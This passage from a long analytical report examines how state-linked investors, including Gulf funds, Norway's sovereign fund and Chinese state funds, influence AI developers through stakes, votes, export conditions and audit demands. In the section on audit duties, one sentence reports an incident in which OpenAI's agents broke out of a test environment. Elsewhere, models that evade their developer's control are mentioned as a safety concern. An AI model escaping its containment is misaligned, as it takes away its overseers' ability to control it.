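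Under this test, a fund wholly owned by the Qatari government would have to file only if it were buying at least 25% of the votes in such a developer. No known state-linked stake in a leading American developer is close to that size. The threshold would be particularly hard to reach at Anthropic, because Class A holders share 49.9% of the general votes. If CFIUS measured the stake by those votes, an investor would need just over half of all Class A shares to reach 25%.

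A separate filing rule covers investments in companies whose critical technologies would need a licence for export to the investor's country. It can apply to a much smaller stake if the investor also gets control, access, a board role or a part in decisions. Some investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom are exempt from parts of the regime, but Singapore and the Gulf states are not on the list of eligible countries.

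A passive stake is attractive because an investor that asks for a board seat may face a review and investigation lasting up to 90 days, and then conditions on how it behaves, while a passive investor can often close the deal immediately. The White House's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 also welcomed passive foreign investment, including shares without votes, board seats or access to private technical information.

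The rules could make it harder for state investors to make AI companies safer. If MGX asked to see a developer's unpublished test results before investing, including details of how the tests worked, that request could count as access to technical information and bring the investment under review. MGX would run less risk of a review if it asked the developer to hire an independent auditor and publish a summary, since this would give MGX nothing private. But an investor with no say in the company's decisions could do little to ensure that the developer acted on the auditor's findings.

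### Anthropic's change of mind about Gulf money

Anthropic's first public decision about Gulf investors concerned a stake owned by FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022. FTX held about 8% of Anthropic, and its administrators sold the shares in 2024 to repay customers. CNBC reported in March of that year that Anthropic had ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. The shares carried no votes, so Anthropic was objecting to Saudi Arabia as an owner even without formal power over the company.

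The objection did not extend to Abu Dhabi. A Mubadala company bought the largest part of the first batch for about $500 million, in the same month that Mubadala co-founded MGX. The money went to FTX's creditors. Semafor's report that Anthropic had at first ruled out the region's money therefore describes the company's own fundraising better than its list of shareholders.

In a July 2025 memo that WIRED obtained, Amodei told staff that Anthropic would now seek investment from the UAE and Qatar. He thought the Middle East had at least $100 billion available and that staying at the frontier would be much harder without it. He admitted that the money would enrich authoritarian governments and said he was not thrilled about this. But he thought "no bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

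Amodei wrote that Anthropic would seek purely financial investments and would still oppose building very large AI training centres in the Middle East, where authoritarian governments could get control of them. He recognised that an investor gains some "soft power" by holding out the prospect of joining future rounds, and that Anthropic might then find the investor's later requests harder to refuse. He planned to find out how much money Anthropic could get without making concessions, and to refuse any that investors requested.

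In early September 2025, the Qatar Investment Authority took part in Anthropic's $13 billion funding round, which valued the company at $183 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Raises $13B At $183B Valuation* (2025). MGX's purchases followed in 2026. None of the announcements of these investments mentions a board seat or a veto.

### Influence without votes

Amodei's worry about soft power is also the best argument that state investors have some influence. Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing in mid-2026, and one investor described its growth to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between expanding too fast and going bankrupt. A company in that position has to think about its next funding round well before it needs the money. If few backers can invest billions of dollars, managers may never propose an option that would upset one of them. A CFIUS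 review of the investor's existing contract would find nothing wrong, because the influence comes from the prospect of future investment.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the strongest evidence that an investor can influence a company without a vote. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Microsoft, the largest investor, had no seat on that board, but it offered to hire Altman and anyone who wanted to follow him. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and within a week Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted to remove him had left. Microsoft's offer was credible because it already supplied OpenAI's computing and could have put the staff to work immediately. A fund with 2% of a company and no chips couldn't have made a credible offer. The staff's threat to leave was probably the main reason the board's decision was reversed,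 though Microsoft's job offer made that threat much stronger.

Anthropic's finances give the argument less support than they would have in 2025. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reported that the company held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Together, these equal 93% of all the money it had raised by then. The November listing, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and the private sale alongside it then raised $107 billion. Adding this to the June figures gives about $239 billion, ignoring what Anthropic earned or spent in between.

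The $239 billion is a lot of money, but Anthropic has agreed to spend close to $800 billion over the coming decade, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). That is an average of $80 billion a year, while its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion amounts to about $67 billion a year. Unless revenue keeps growing, the $239 billion will run down. Anthropic will probably want outside money again, and Amodei has said that he would like to borrow some of it, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026).

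Anthropic can now raise money from more sources. When Amodei wrote the memo, Anthropic's latest valuation was $61.5 billion, less than the Gulf capital he had in mind. Sixteen months later, the company raised more than $107 billion in a single week from public investors and technology companies. Even if MGX gave Anthropic all of the roughly $10 billion it plans to invest each year, that would cover only an eighth of Anthropic's average annual commitments. If MGX stopped investing, Anthropic would notice the loss but could manage without the money.

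If dependence produces influence, Amazon and Google should have far more influence over Anthropic than any state. Anthropic must pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion for cloud computing whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mowshowitz quotes. These payments give the two companies a reason to keep Anthropic healthy, but the companies also run much of the hardware that its models need.

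OpenAI is the better place to look for the kind of influence Amodei described. It is still private, with a stock market listing reportedly planned for 2027, and its losses deepened in the second quarter of 2026 while Anthropic made a small operating profit. MGX has invested in OpenAI repeatedly. A few large investors also matter most in private rounds, because the company negotiates with each of them and the public learns only their names.

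There is no documented case of a foreign state investor changing a decision by Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI about releasing a model or making it safer. After taking Qatari and Emirati money, Anthropic did restrict access to Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. In its prospectus, the company presented the restriction as a safety decision, and the model's abilities are enough to explain it. Anthropic has also chosen not to build image and video generators, to save computing power for research and safety.

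*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the broader accusation that fundraising and competition drive Anthropic's decisions more than its safety rules do. This may be true, but it would apply equally to a company with only American investors.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence against soft power. Anthropic's dealings with the Gulf have leaked before and journalists are looking for more, so a case might have come to light. But investors can make requests in private, and managers can act on what they think investors want without being asked. Release decisions may also be the wrong place to look. The memo suggests that the Gulf states are more likely to ask for large computing centres on their own territory, which Amodei said he would refuse. If Anthropic announced such a centre in Abu Dhabi, with MGX as both partner and shareholder,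 that would be better evidence of soft power than anything in its release record so far.

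## Have state-linked investors pushed AI companies towards audits and safeguards?

Norway's sovereign wealth fund has publicly asked AI companies for independent audits since 2023, with little visible success. Shareholders at Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, rejected every AI proposal that the fund is known to have backed. Binding controls have come from governments. Some of the most detailed apply to G42 in Abu Dhabi, but they do much more to keep American technology away from China than to establish whether a model is dangerous.

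### What Norway asks for

Norges Bank Investment Management, part of Norway's central bank, runs the fund. In August 2023 its chief executive, Tangen, and its chief governance officer, Smith Ihenacho, used *Responsible artificial intelligence* to set out what they expected of the companies the fund invests in. They wanted boards to answer for how their companies use AI, developers to be able to explain how they trained and tested a system, and systems that pose particularly severe risks to face additional controls. They also wanted AI systems and risk management to be "independently verified and regularly audited over time".

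A developer could do all of this without publishing a model. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho asked companies to give information to trusted third parties, such as auditors and regulators, so that those parties could verify the system. They were asking for models to be audited, whether open or closed.

The fund's motive is financial. Its objective is the highest possible return at an acceptable level of risk, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Responsible investment 2025*. It owns part of almost every large listed company, so harm that one AI developer causes can reduce the value of its other holdings. Tangen and Smith Ihenacho similarly welcomed regulation because clear rules on liability would make markets more predictable. The fund still was not cautious about AI itself. Tangen said that companies that ignored AI "would disqualify themselves as being complete morons", according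 to Reuters' *Norway wealth fund to firms* (2023).

### How the fund has voted

Shareholders in an American company can put a proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. Most proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore even one that wins a majority. The Norwegian fund aims to publish its votes five days before each meeting and explains those it casts against the board, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Our voting*. This makes its position on AI unusually easy to check.

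| Meeting | Proposal | Fund's vote | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Outside assessment of how Alphabet limits AI-generated misinformation | For | 9.3% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on risks to customers' data | For | 6.0% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Add AI risk to the audit committee's duties | Against | 3.7% |
| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Against | 12.2% |
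| Alphabet, June 2026 | Report on water use and AI | Against | 1.5% |
| Meta, 2026 | Data protection assessment of AI chatbots | For | Unknown |
| Meta, 2026 | Report on improper use of outside data to develop AI | Against | Unknown |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on operating in countries with serious human rights concerns | For | Over 27% |
| Microsoft, December 2025 | Report on whether Microsoft's checks stop customers misusing its AI and cloud services | Against | Over 26% |
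| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on AI-generated misinformation | For | Unknown |
| Microsoft, December 2024 | Report on where AI training data comes from | Against | Unknown |
| Amazon, May 2025 | Assessment of human rights risks from AI | Unknown | Over 10% |

The Alphabet misinformation proposal came closest to asking for an audit, because it called for an outside assessor. Norges Bank Investment Management supported it, but it had no chance of passing because Alphabet's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control 52.7% of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings, estimates that the proposal would have received 28.6% of the vote without that class of share, so it lacked majority support among outside shareholders too.

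The fund's own votes make little difference at Alphabet. An investor with 1% of the ordinary voting shares would have about 58 million votes, equal to 0.4% of the total and about 5% of the votes the misinformation proposal received.

The fund's support may matter more as a signal to other investors. Before the Alphabet meeting, a coalition of more than 40 investors campaigned for the proposal on customer data, which asked how gaps in Alphabet's oversight could help governments use its products for surveillance. In *World's largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight* (Nolan, 2026), the coalition's leader, Zevin Asset Management, said the fund's backing showed that the concern went beyond "a handful of investors". Even so, the proposal won only 6% of the votes, or an estimated 18.5% excluding the founders' class of shares.

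The fund opposed the proposal to give Alphabet's audit committee responsibility for AI risk because it saw no significant gap in the company's management of that risk. Alphabet had created a separate risk and compliance committee in October 2025, after agreeing to do so to settle a shareholder lawsuit over antitrust. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* treats the new committee as the one case in which a proposal may have influenced the company before the vote, but the lawsuit is a better explanation.

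### A better test at Microsoft

No founder controls a majority of the votes at Microsoft. Fouche and Adomaitis reported that the Norwegian fund owned 1.35% of the company in mid-2025, a holding worth $50 billion and its second largest, after its stake in Nvidia.

At the December 2025 meeting, the fund supported a proposal that GeekWire describes as aimed at Microsoft's data centres in Saudi Arabia and countries with similar human rights records. One state-linked investor was therefore questioning a project in another state-linked investor's home country, which suggests that such investors do not always push companies in the same direction.

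The fund opposed a second proposal at that meeting, which asked Microsoft to report on whether its human rights checks worked. Skjeseth (2025), in *Norway*, reported the vote, which followed accounts of the Israeli military using Microsoft products for mass surveillance. Both proposals failed, with almost equal support. Six months later, the fund voted for an outside assessment of human rights checks at Palantir, a data-analysis company that works for military and intelligence agencies, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Vår stemmegivning*. The fund may have thought Microsoft's existing checks were better than Palantir's, but its general support for independent verification is still a poor guide to how it will vote.

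Microsoft's shareholders will vote again on 8 December 2026 on a proposal about misuse of the company's AI and cloud services. The proposal's backers hold more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, almost four times as much as last year's backers, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). The other three shareholder proposals concern climate disclosures, data operations in conflict zones and separating the roles of chairman and chief executive, and the board opposes all four, according to *Microsoft Aktie* (2026).

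Amazon's ballot has become less relevant to AI safety. Its shareholders rejected all eight outside proposals in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Amazon investors again reject all shareholder proposals* (2025). One, for an AI human rights assessment, received over 10% of the vote, according to Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals*. All four proposals in 2026 also failed, and Boardroom Alpha's list of them includes nothing on AI safety or audits.

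The proposals in the table were about misinformation, privacy, human rights and the sources of training data, which are all reasonable concerns for a shareholder. None addressed whether a frontier model could help someone build a weapon or could evade its developer's control. A company could agree to every proposal without letting an outsider test its best model for dangerous abilities.

### Votes and private conversations

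Norway's public broadcaster, NRK, examined how the fund had voted on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013. It concluded that the fund had repeatedly voted against proposals that seemed to match its own expectations, including some on the ethics and risks of AI, according to Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg*. MojaNorwegia.pl's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026) reported that the fund had supported 89.8% of management's proposals and opposed 54.6% of shareholders' proposals.

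The fund says that boards know their companies best and that a minority shareholder should avoid managing the details. According to TRT World's *Norway's $1.8T wealth fund falls short on climate ambitions*, an official told Reuters that the fund considers whether a proposal's subject matters financially, how prescriptive the proposal is and how much it covers. The fund often rejects proposals whose wording resembles its own expectations. It backed 73 sustainability proposals in 2025, down from 160 the year before, according to IPE (2026).

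This is a fair defence of any single vote, since a badly written proposal can deserve to fail even if its aim is good. But the fund also says it has more influence through private conversations with companies, which outsiders can't check as they can a vote. The claim would be much more convincing if a leading AI developer had said that one of those conversations led it to hire an auditor.

Shareholders may also get fewer chances to vote. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, has moved to end federal oversight of shareholder proposals. Holloway (2026) reported in *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* that Microsoft had agreed to keep accepting proposals through 2027. Companies that make no such promise could make it harder for investors to raise AI risks in public.

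### GIC, Temasek, the Qatari fund and MGX

Other state investors in AI developers are expected to disclose less. Singapore's GIC and Temasek and the Qatar Investment Authority belong to the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds, whose members endorse a voluntary code, the Santiago Principles. Under the code, a fund should publish its general approach to voting at listed companies, but it can comply fully without disclosing individual votes or mentioning AI.

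The code would also have revealed nothing about these funds' shares in Anthropic, which was private until November 2026, or MGX's shares in OpenAI, which is still private, because private companies do not publish the results of shareholder votes. MGX has publicly praised Anthropic's safety research, but that is not a request for an audit. Temasek's stated policy is to leave business decisions to the boards and managers of the companies it owns, which suggests that it would rarely demand an audit openly.

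The Norwegian fund buys shares in large listed companies across the world, so Anthropic's listing means it will probably own Anthropic shares if it doesn't already. Its votes at Anthropic would be the first regular public record of what a state-linked investor wants from a company whose main business is frontier AI. The founders would still decide the results, because they hold 50.1% of the votes.

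### What finance research says about state shareholders

Researchers have studied sovereign funds as shareholders for well over a decade, mostly by looking at share prices. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), Bortolotti, Fotak and Megginson compared about 1,000 purchases of shares in listed companies by sovereign funds with about 6,000 purchases by private financial investors. For each purchase, they estimated how the share price would have moved anyway and subtracted that from the actual movement:

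abnormal return = actual return − expected return

If a share rose by 3% when the purchase became public, and general market movement explained 1%, the abnormal return was 2%. Prices rose after both kinds of purchase, but less when the buyer was a sovereign fund. The gap, called the sovereign wealth fund discount, was between two and three percentage points, or $2 billion to $3 billion for a company worth $100 billion. Profitability and sales growth also tended to fall over the next three years at companies in which sovereign funds had invested.

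One explanation is that sovereign funds are too passive. A large private investor might question a weak strategy or press for a new chief executive, which would also benefit other shareholders. A foreign state fund may avoid doing so for fear of a political backlash. *Quiet Leviathans*, an earlier version of the paper, emphasised this explanation.

The published version points more towards political interference. The discount was larger when a fund took a board seat, and when a fund under strict government control bought a larger stake. Passivity doesn't explain that pattern well, since a passive fund should do no more damage with a board seat than without one. Both explanations may be right about different funds, with some too passive to provide oversight and others using their influence to pursue their government's aims.

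Dewenter, Han and Malatesta (2010), however, studied 227 purchases by sovereign wealth funds in *Firm Values and Sovereign Wealth Fund Investments* and found that the funds were often active shareholders. Their evidence included later events suggesting that the funds monitored or influenced the companies.

A later study is more relevant to audits because it looked at the Norwegian fund's public demands. *Firms' Reaction to Changes in the Governance Preferences of Active Institutional Owners* (Aguilera, Bermejo, Capapé and colleagues, 2019) found that after the fund published its expectations on corporate governance in 2012, it shifted its investments towards companies that matched them, and companies in its portfolio improved their governance. A large, patient investor may therefore get results by publishing what it wants, even if it rarely wins a vote. The fund's 2023 statement on AI could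 work in the same way, although hiring an extra independent director is much easier than opening a frontier model to outside testers.

*The Global Sustainability Footprint of Sovereign Wealth Funds* (Liang and Renneboog, 2020) found that sovereign funds tended to buy into companies that already had good or improving scores on environmental, social and governance measures. State funds may choose AI developers in a similar way, which would make it harder to tell whether their investment led to any safeguards. Anthropic, for example, was already known for its work on safety when MGX invested.

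These studies measured share prices, profits and governance at ordinary listed companies, so they are only indirect evidence about AI. They do not support the assumption that state ownership by itself brings closer scrutiny.

### Microsoft's conditions for G42

Evidence of an investor imposing controls is much clearer where a technology company has invested in a state-linked one. In April 2024, Microsoft agreed to pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake in G42. Mubadala is a G42 shareholder, and Sheikh Tahnoon chairs both G42 and MGX. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI services on Microsoft's cloud.

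The companies also signed what Microsoft calls an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement, which they negotiated in consultation with the US and UAE governments. In it, they made binding commitments about security and the responsible use of AI. They have not published the full text, but its known parts cover physical and digital security, compliance with American export controls, and checks on who G42's customers are. G42 also agreed to remove Chinese equipment, including Huawei hardware, from its operations.

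The agreement gave Microsoft a board seat at G42, which is linked to a foreign state, and a way to enforce G42's detailed commitments. Smith told Reuters in May 2024 that Microsoft could impose financial penalties if G42 broke the terms, and could pursue them through arbitration in London. No foreign state investor is known to have similar rights over a leading American developer.

But G42 probably gave up its Chinese suppliers because of pressure from the US government, not because of Microsoft's investment. G42 needed advanced American chips, and Washington controlled their export. In December 2023, four months before the Microsoft announcement, G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work with both sides. The contract that came with Microsoft's money turned the US government's pressure into specific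 duties.

### Conditions on chips for the Gulf

The US government now attaches similar duties to chip exports, whether or not the buyer has an American shareholder. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. It required both companies to meet strict security and reporting conditions meant to stop them passing the chips, or access to them, to Chinese users.

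Microsoft had received its own licences for the UAE by then. It said that approvals in September 2025 allowed it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100 chips, in addition to the equivalent of 21,500 it already had there. The A100 is an older chip that the industry uses as a unit of measurement.

Stargate UAE is the largest project affected. G42 is building the one-gigawatt data centre as part of the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. The UAE promised to align its national security rules with American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. It also agreed to help pay for data centres of equal power in the United States, a condition that does not make either country's models safer.

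The UAE has therefore gained less control over American AI companies by investing in them than the United States has gained over Emirati companies that need American chips. MGX owns shares in OpenAI but has no publicly known power to demand an audit, while the UAE has to accept inspections and reporting because one of its companies wants American chips.

### Security, loyalty and safety

The controls on G42 deal mainly with security and loyalty. A security audit tests whether an unauthorised person could get at chips, model weights or customers' data. A loyalty check establishes whether the company has suppliers, owners or customers that tie it to a rival state. Removing Huawei equipment serves both purposes, but it gives no information about how a model behaves.

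A safety audit tests how a model behaves, for example whether it would help with a biological attack or break its instructions when it had a chance to cheat. A G42 data centre could account for every chip and contain no Chinese hardware but still host a model that fails both tests, and a model that passes them could run in a poorly secured building.

The two kinds of audit overlap, because a developer loses control of a closed model once someone steals its weights. Containing a dangerous model therefore requires good security, but security isn't enough, because authorised users can also cause harm.

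These controls also have not pushed Abu Dhabi towards keeping its own models closed. After accepting Microsoft's conditions, G42 helped launch the second edition of K2 Think as an open model. The US government cared about where American technology went, and the known conditions allowed G42 and its partners to publish their own models.

### Where audit duties have come from

The main recent requirements and promises to let outsiders examine frontier AI developers came from lawmakers, regulators, company executives and the White House. There is no public evidence that a state-linked investor initiated any of these requirements or promises.

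In Europe, the push towards audits and safeguards came from legislation. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, before MGX first invested in OpenAI. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, request access to the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Norwegian fund called for comprehensive regulation of AI in 2023, but European lawmakers were already negotiating the act, so the fund was at most one supporter among many.

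Illinois passed its own AI audit law in 2026. Like the EU's powers, the audit duty comes from a legislature and applies to a developer regardless of who owns its shares. The duty stays in place even if a shareholder sells its stake or loses interest in safety when the share price rises.

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access to the company similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) places these promises after a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment, and after an Anthropic researcher publicly resigned over the risks. Both events are more plausible causes than a request from GIC or MGX. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and its executives may have thought that outside evaluators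 would reassure buyers, but that would apply to all buyers, not just state-linked ones.

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House accord, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces embarrassment rather than a legal penalty. The US government owned shares in Intel at the time, but Intel wasn't one of the six.

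Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that embedded evaluators will be too weak unless they have three things that bank supervisors have, namely pay that does not depend on the company they examine, a range of increasingly strong measures, and the power to halt an activity. They note that an evaluator with a desk at the company and a right to publish can warn people about a dangerous training run but can't stop it. Three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they could benefit if companies adopted their ideas. Their comparison with banking is still useful because it distinguishes seeing a problem from having the power to act on it.

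One proposal is for sovereign funds to ask every AI developer they own who can stop a dangerous system, who outside the company checks that decision, and what happens when AI development moves faster than anyone can check it. The funds would publish which companies had answered, then vote accordingly. This would require little of an investor like Norway's fund and fits what that fund has wanted since 2023. It would probably achieve more than another vote on misinformation, since the public could compare the answers. But publicity alone would not give anyone the power to stop a training run.

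An investor could get closer to that power by writing it into a contract before investing. Microsoft's agreement with G42 shows that an investor can attach security duties to a stake and set penalties for breaking them. GIC, MGX and the Qatar fund could in principle have asked for independent safety tests in the same way when Anthropic was raising private capital. But seeking access to the detailed results might have brought a foreign fund's investment under CFIUS review. The funds would also have risked losing their place in funding rounds that many other investors wanted to join. Microsoft could be more demanding because G42 had few other ways to get what it needed.

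## What has state money changed at DeepSeek and other Chinese companies?

State money has made little visible difference to what Chinese AI companies publish. DeepSeek was publishing its best models long before it gained a state shareholder in June 2026, and it has continued to do so since. Another developer, Z.ai, opened its flagship model a few months after several local governments invested in it. Beijing has a great deal of power over these companies, but most of it comes from content rules, licences and export controls, which apply to a company regardless of who owns it.

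### DeepSeek's first outside investors

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, turned down outside capital for years and paid for research through High-Flyer, his quantitative hedge fund. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised about 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from Liang himself and a group of new investors. The company never announced the round, and some of the best evidence about it comes from a luggage maker, Anhui Korrun, which had to disclose a small indirect investment to the stock exchange. A fund that Anhui Korrun had put money into paid 2.9 billion yuan for 0.8265% of DeepSeek, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. That implies a valuation of

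2.9 billion yuan ÷ 0.8265% = 351 billion yuan.

Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) likewise puts DeepSeek's value after the round at more than 350 billion yuan. *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) cites one source for a higher figure, about 400 billion yuan.

Most outside investors got no shares in DeepSeek itself. Tencent, the owner of WeChat, invested 10 billion yuan and the battery maker CATL invested 5 billion, according to CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* (2026), but both had to go through a limited partnership that Liang manages. They have no votes and cannot sell for five years. Liang made an exception for the National AI fund, which bought its stake directly and kept its voting rights. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026)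 calls this the only exception.

The fund invested about 1 billion yuan, so its share of the company was roughly

1 billion yuan ÷ 350 billion yuan = 0.29%,

or 0.25% at the higher valuation. Tencent paid ten times as much and cannot vote at all.

CIW goes much further than the evidence when it concludes from this that Beijing now has direct governance over DeepSeek's plans for future models, licensing decisions and foreign deals. A shareholder with 0.29% of the votes cannot outvote Liang, and none of the reports describes a veto or any special power over particular decisions. The fund's direct holding may be more useful as a source of information. Chinese company law lets a shareholder in a limited liability company inspect and copy board resolutions and financial reports. Tencent has no such right over DeepSeek because it is a partner in Liang's partnership.

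Accounts of Liang's share differ. Mint reported that he held nearly 90% before the round. CIW gives about 84%, but describes it in one place as his share before the round and in another as his share after it. If the round consisted entirely of new shares at a valuation of 350 billion yuan, those shares made up 14.3% of the company, and Liang's contribution of 20 billion yuan bought 5.7%. He would then have finished with about 78% if he started with 84%, or about 83% if he started with 90%. The 84% figure therefore fits better as his share after the round.

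His voting power is larger than his share. In April his direct holding rose from 1% to 34%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek increases registered capital by over 50pc* (2026), and a partnership he controls held the other 66%.

Accounts also differ on whether the National AI fund can sell its stake during the five-year lock-up. The Paypers' *DeepSeek raises USD 7 bln in debut funding round* and CIW, which cites Forbes, both report that the fund is exempt. Mint describes the lock-up without mentioning an exemption. If it is exempt, the fund could threaten to sell, but the sale of its 0.29% stake would do DeepSeek little harm beyond embarrassment.

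The fund at one stage planned to lead the round, Mint reported, before cutting its investment to about $150 million. Liang may have refused to give it a larger stake, since he could put up 20 billion yuan himself and had many other willing backers. Officials may equally have decided that they did not need a large stake to influence a company in Hangzhou.

### The October round

DeepSeek soon began a second funding round, suspended it in the summer, and resumed it in August at a valuation of around 500 billion yuan before the new money, according to Yicai Global's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion*. It increased its target from 50 billion yuan to 80 billion during the talks and raised about 100 billion (The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*). The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion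 Funding* reports that the investors included some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions.

DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan at a post-investment valuation of 615.5 billion, according to company records cited in World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. The new money therefore bought 17.1% of the company. A partnership run by a firm that Liang owns holds 17.3%, so nearly all of the money seems to have come through it. The partnership's 31 new partners include the state-owned telecom operators China Mobile and China Telecom, and CITIC Securities, a state-controlled broker.

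China Mobile's investment arm has 7.65% of the partnership, which gives it an indirect share in DeepSeek of

7.65% × 17.3% = 1.3%.

That cost around 8 billion yuan, eight times what the National AI fund spent in June. Together, state investors supplied at least 21 billion yuan, more than a fifth of the round, for about 3.4% of DeepSeek. The National AI fund's own stake would have shrunk to about 0.24% unless it bought more. In four months, the state's claim on DeepSeek's profits grew more than tenfold, but its votes barely changed because most outside investors other than the national-level fund have no vote.

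World Journal also reported that some state investors stayed out because they would not invest through the partnership, and that those who accepted had almost no room to negotiate and received limited information. State-owned companies wanted a stake badly enough to accept worse terms than an ordinary venture capital firm would expect, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing was buying control.

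A stock market listing could change the balance. DeepSeek has hired CITIC Securities, one of its investors, to prepare a possible listing on Shanghai's STAR Market, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek wrapping up $15 billion fundraising to fuel AI race* (2026). A prospectus would have to set out who can vote and on what. The listing would also need clearance from the exchange and China's securities regulator, which would give the state a say in DeepSeek's finances that does not depend on owning shares.

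### What DeepSeek has published

Liang has argued for openness since before he had investors. He said that keeping a model closed gives only a short-lived advantage in the face of disruptive technology, and that lasting value lies in the team and its culture, according to cnyes' *AI界最強鯰魚！DeepSeek兩年衝出兆元身價 市場為何又開始懷疑？* (2025). At a meeting in 2026, he told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open and that this was compatible with making money, The Standard reported.

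DeepSeek's releases up to now match what he said:

| Date | Event | What DeepSeek published | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | V3 | Weights | DeepSeek's own, which bars some uses |
| January 2025 | R1 | Weights | MIT |
| December 2025 | V3.2 | Weights | MIT |
| April 2026 | V4 | Weights | MIT |
| June 2026 | First outside funding round | | |
| September 2026 | V4.1-Flash | Weights | Unknown |
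| October 2026 | DeepInfer, software for running models efficiently | Source code | Unknown |
| October 2026 | Second funding round | | |

The MIT licence lets anyone use, alter and sell what it covers, provided they keep the copyright notice. DeepSeek switched to it from a more restrictive licence 17 months before the state fund invested, so that choice can't be attributed to the fund.

The later evidence is weaker, because V4.1-Flash belongs to DeepSeek's cheaper Flash line and Liang's promise was about the most advanced models. Releasing a new top model with its weights would be stronger evidence. Liang also stated his plans before the state fund and the operators paid, so they knew about the plans when they invested, which suggests that openness did not deter them.

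If an investor eventually persuades DeepSeek to hold back a model, that investor may well be private. Some investors have pressed the company to find more ways to charge users, according to Mint. A developer can charge more easily for a model that customers cannot download and run elsewhere.

### Z.ai and Moonshot

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing and has taken money from several local governments. In March 2025 state investors in Hangzhou put in more than 1 billion yuan, followed by 500 million from a state-owned group in Zhuhai and 300 million from Chengdu. Two Shanghai state investors added 1 billion that July. Z.ai said the Hangzhou money would help it serve businesses in the surrounding province, and city governments usually want local benefits like this from their investments.

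Z.ai had published small models since 2023, but in January 2024 it kept its flagship, GLM-4, closed. In July 2025, four months after the Hangzhou investment, it released the weights of its new flagship, GLM-4.5, under the MIT licence. DeepSeek's R1 is a more likely cause of this change than state money, because its success in January 2025 showed Chinese developers how much attention an open model could win. Z.ai also already had some state investors while GLM-4 was closed.

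Z.ai was still releasing model weights after it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. That August, it released the weights of GLM-5.3 after reviewing the model's security and warning organisations about weaknesses in their systems, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*.

Moonshot, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, has also taken state-linked money, along with investment from Alibaba and Tencent. It is private and hasn't published what its state investors paid or which rights they got. Its early models were available only as a service. In July 2025 it published the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 under a version of the MIT licence that requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. A year later it published the larger K3.

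Comparing these companies with Chinese developers that have no state investors would help, but there may not be many. State-affiliated investors supplied more than 90% of the committed capital that one data provider tracked in China's private equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021, according to *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026). When nearly all the money in a market has some connection with the state, having a state shareholder does little to distinguish one company from another.

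### What government venture capital does

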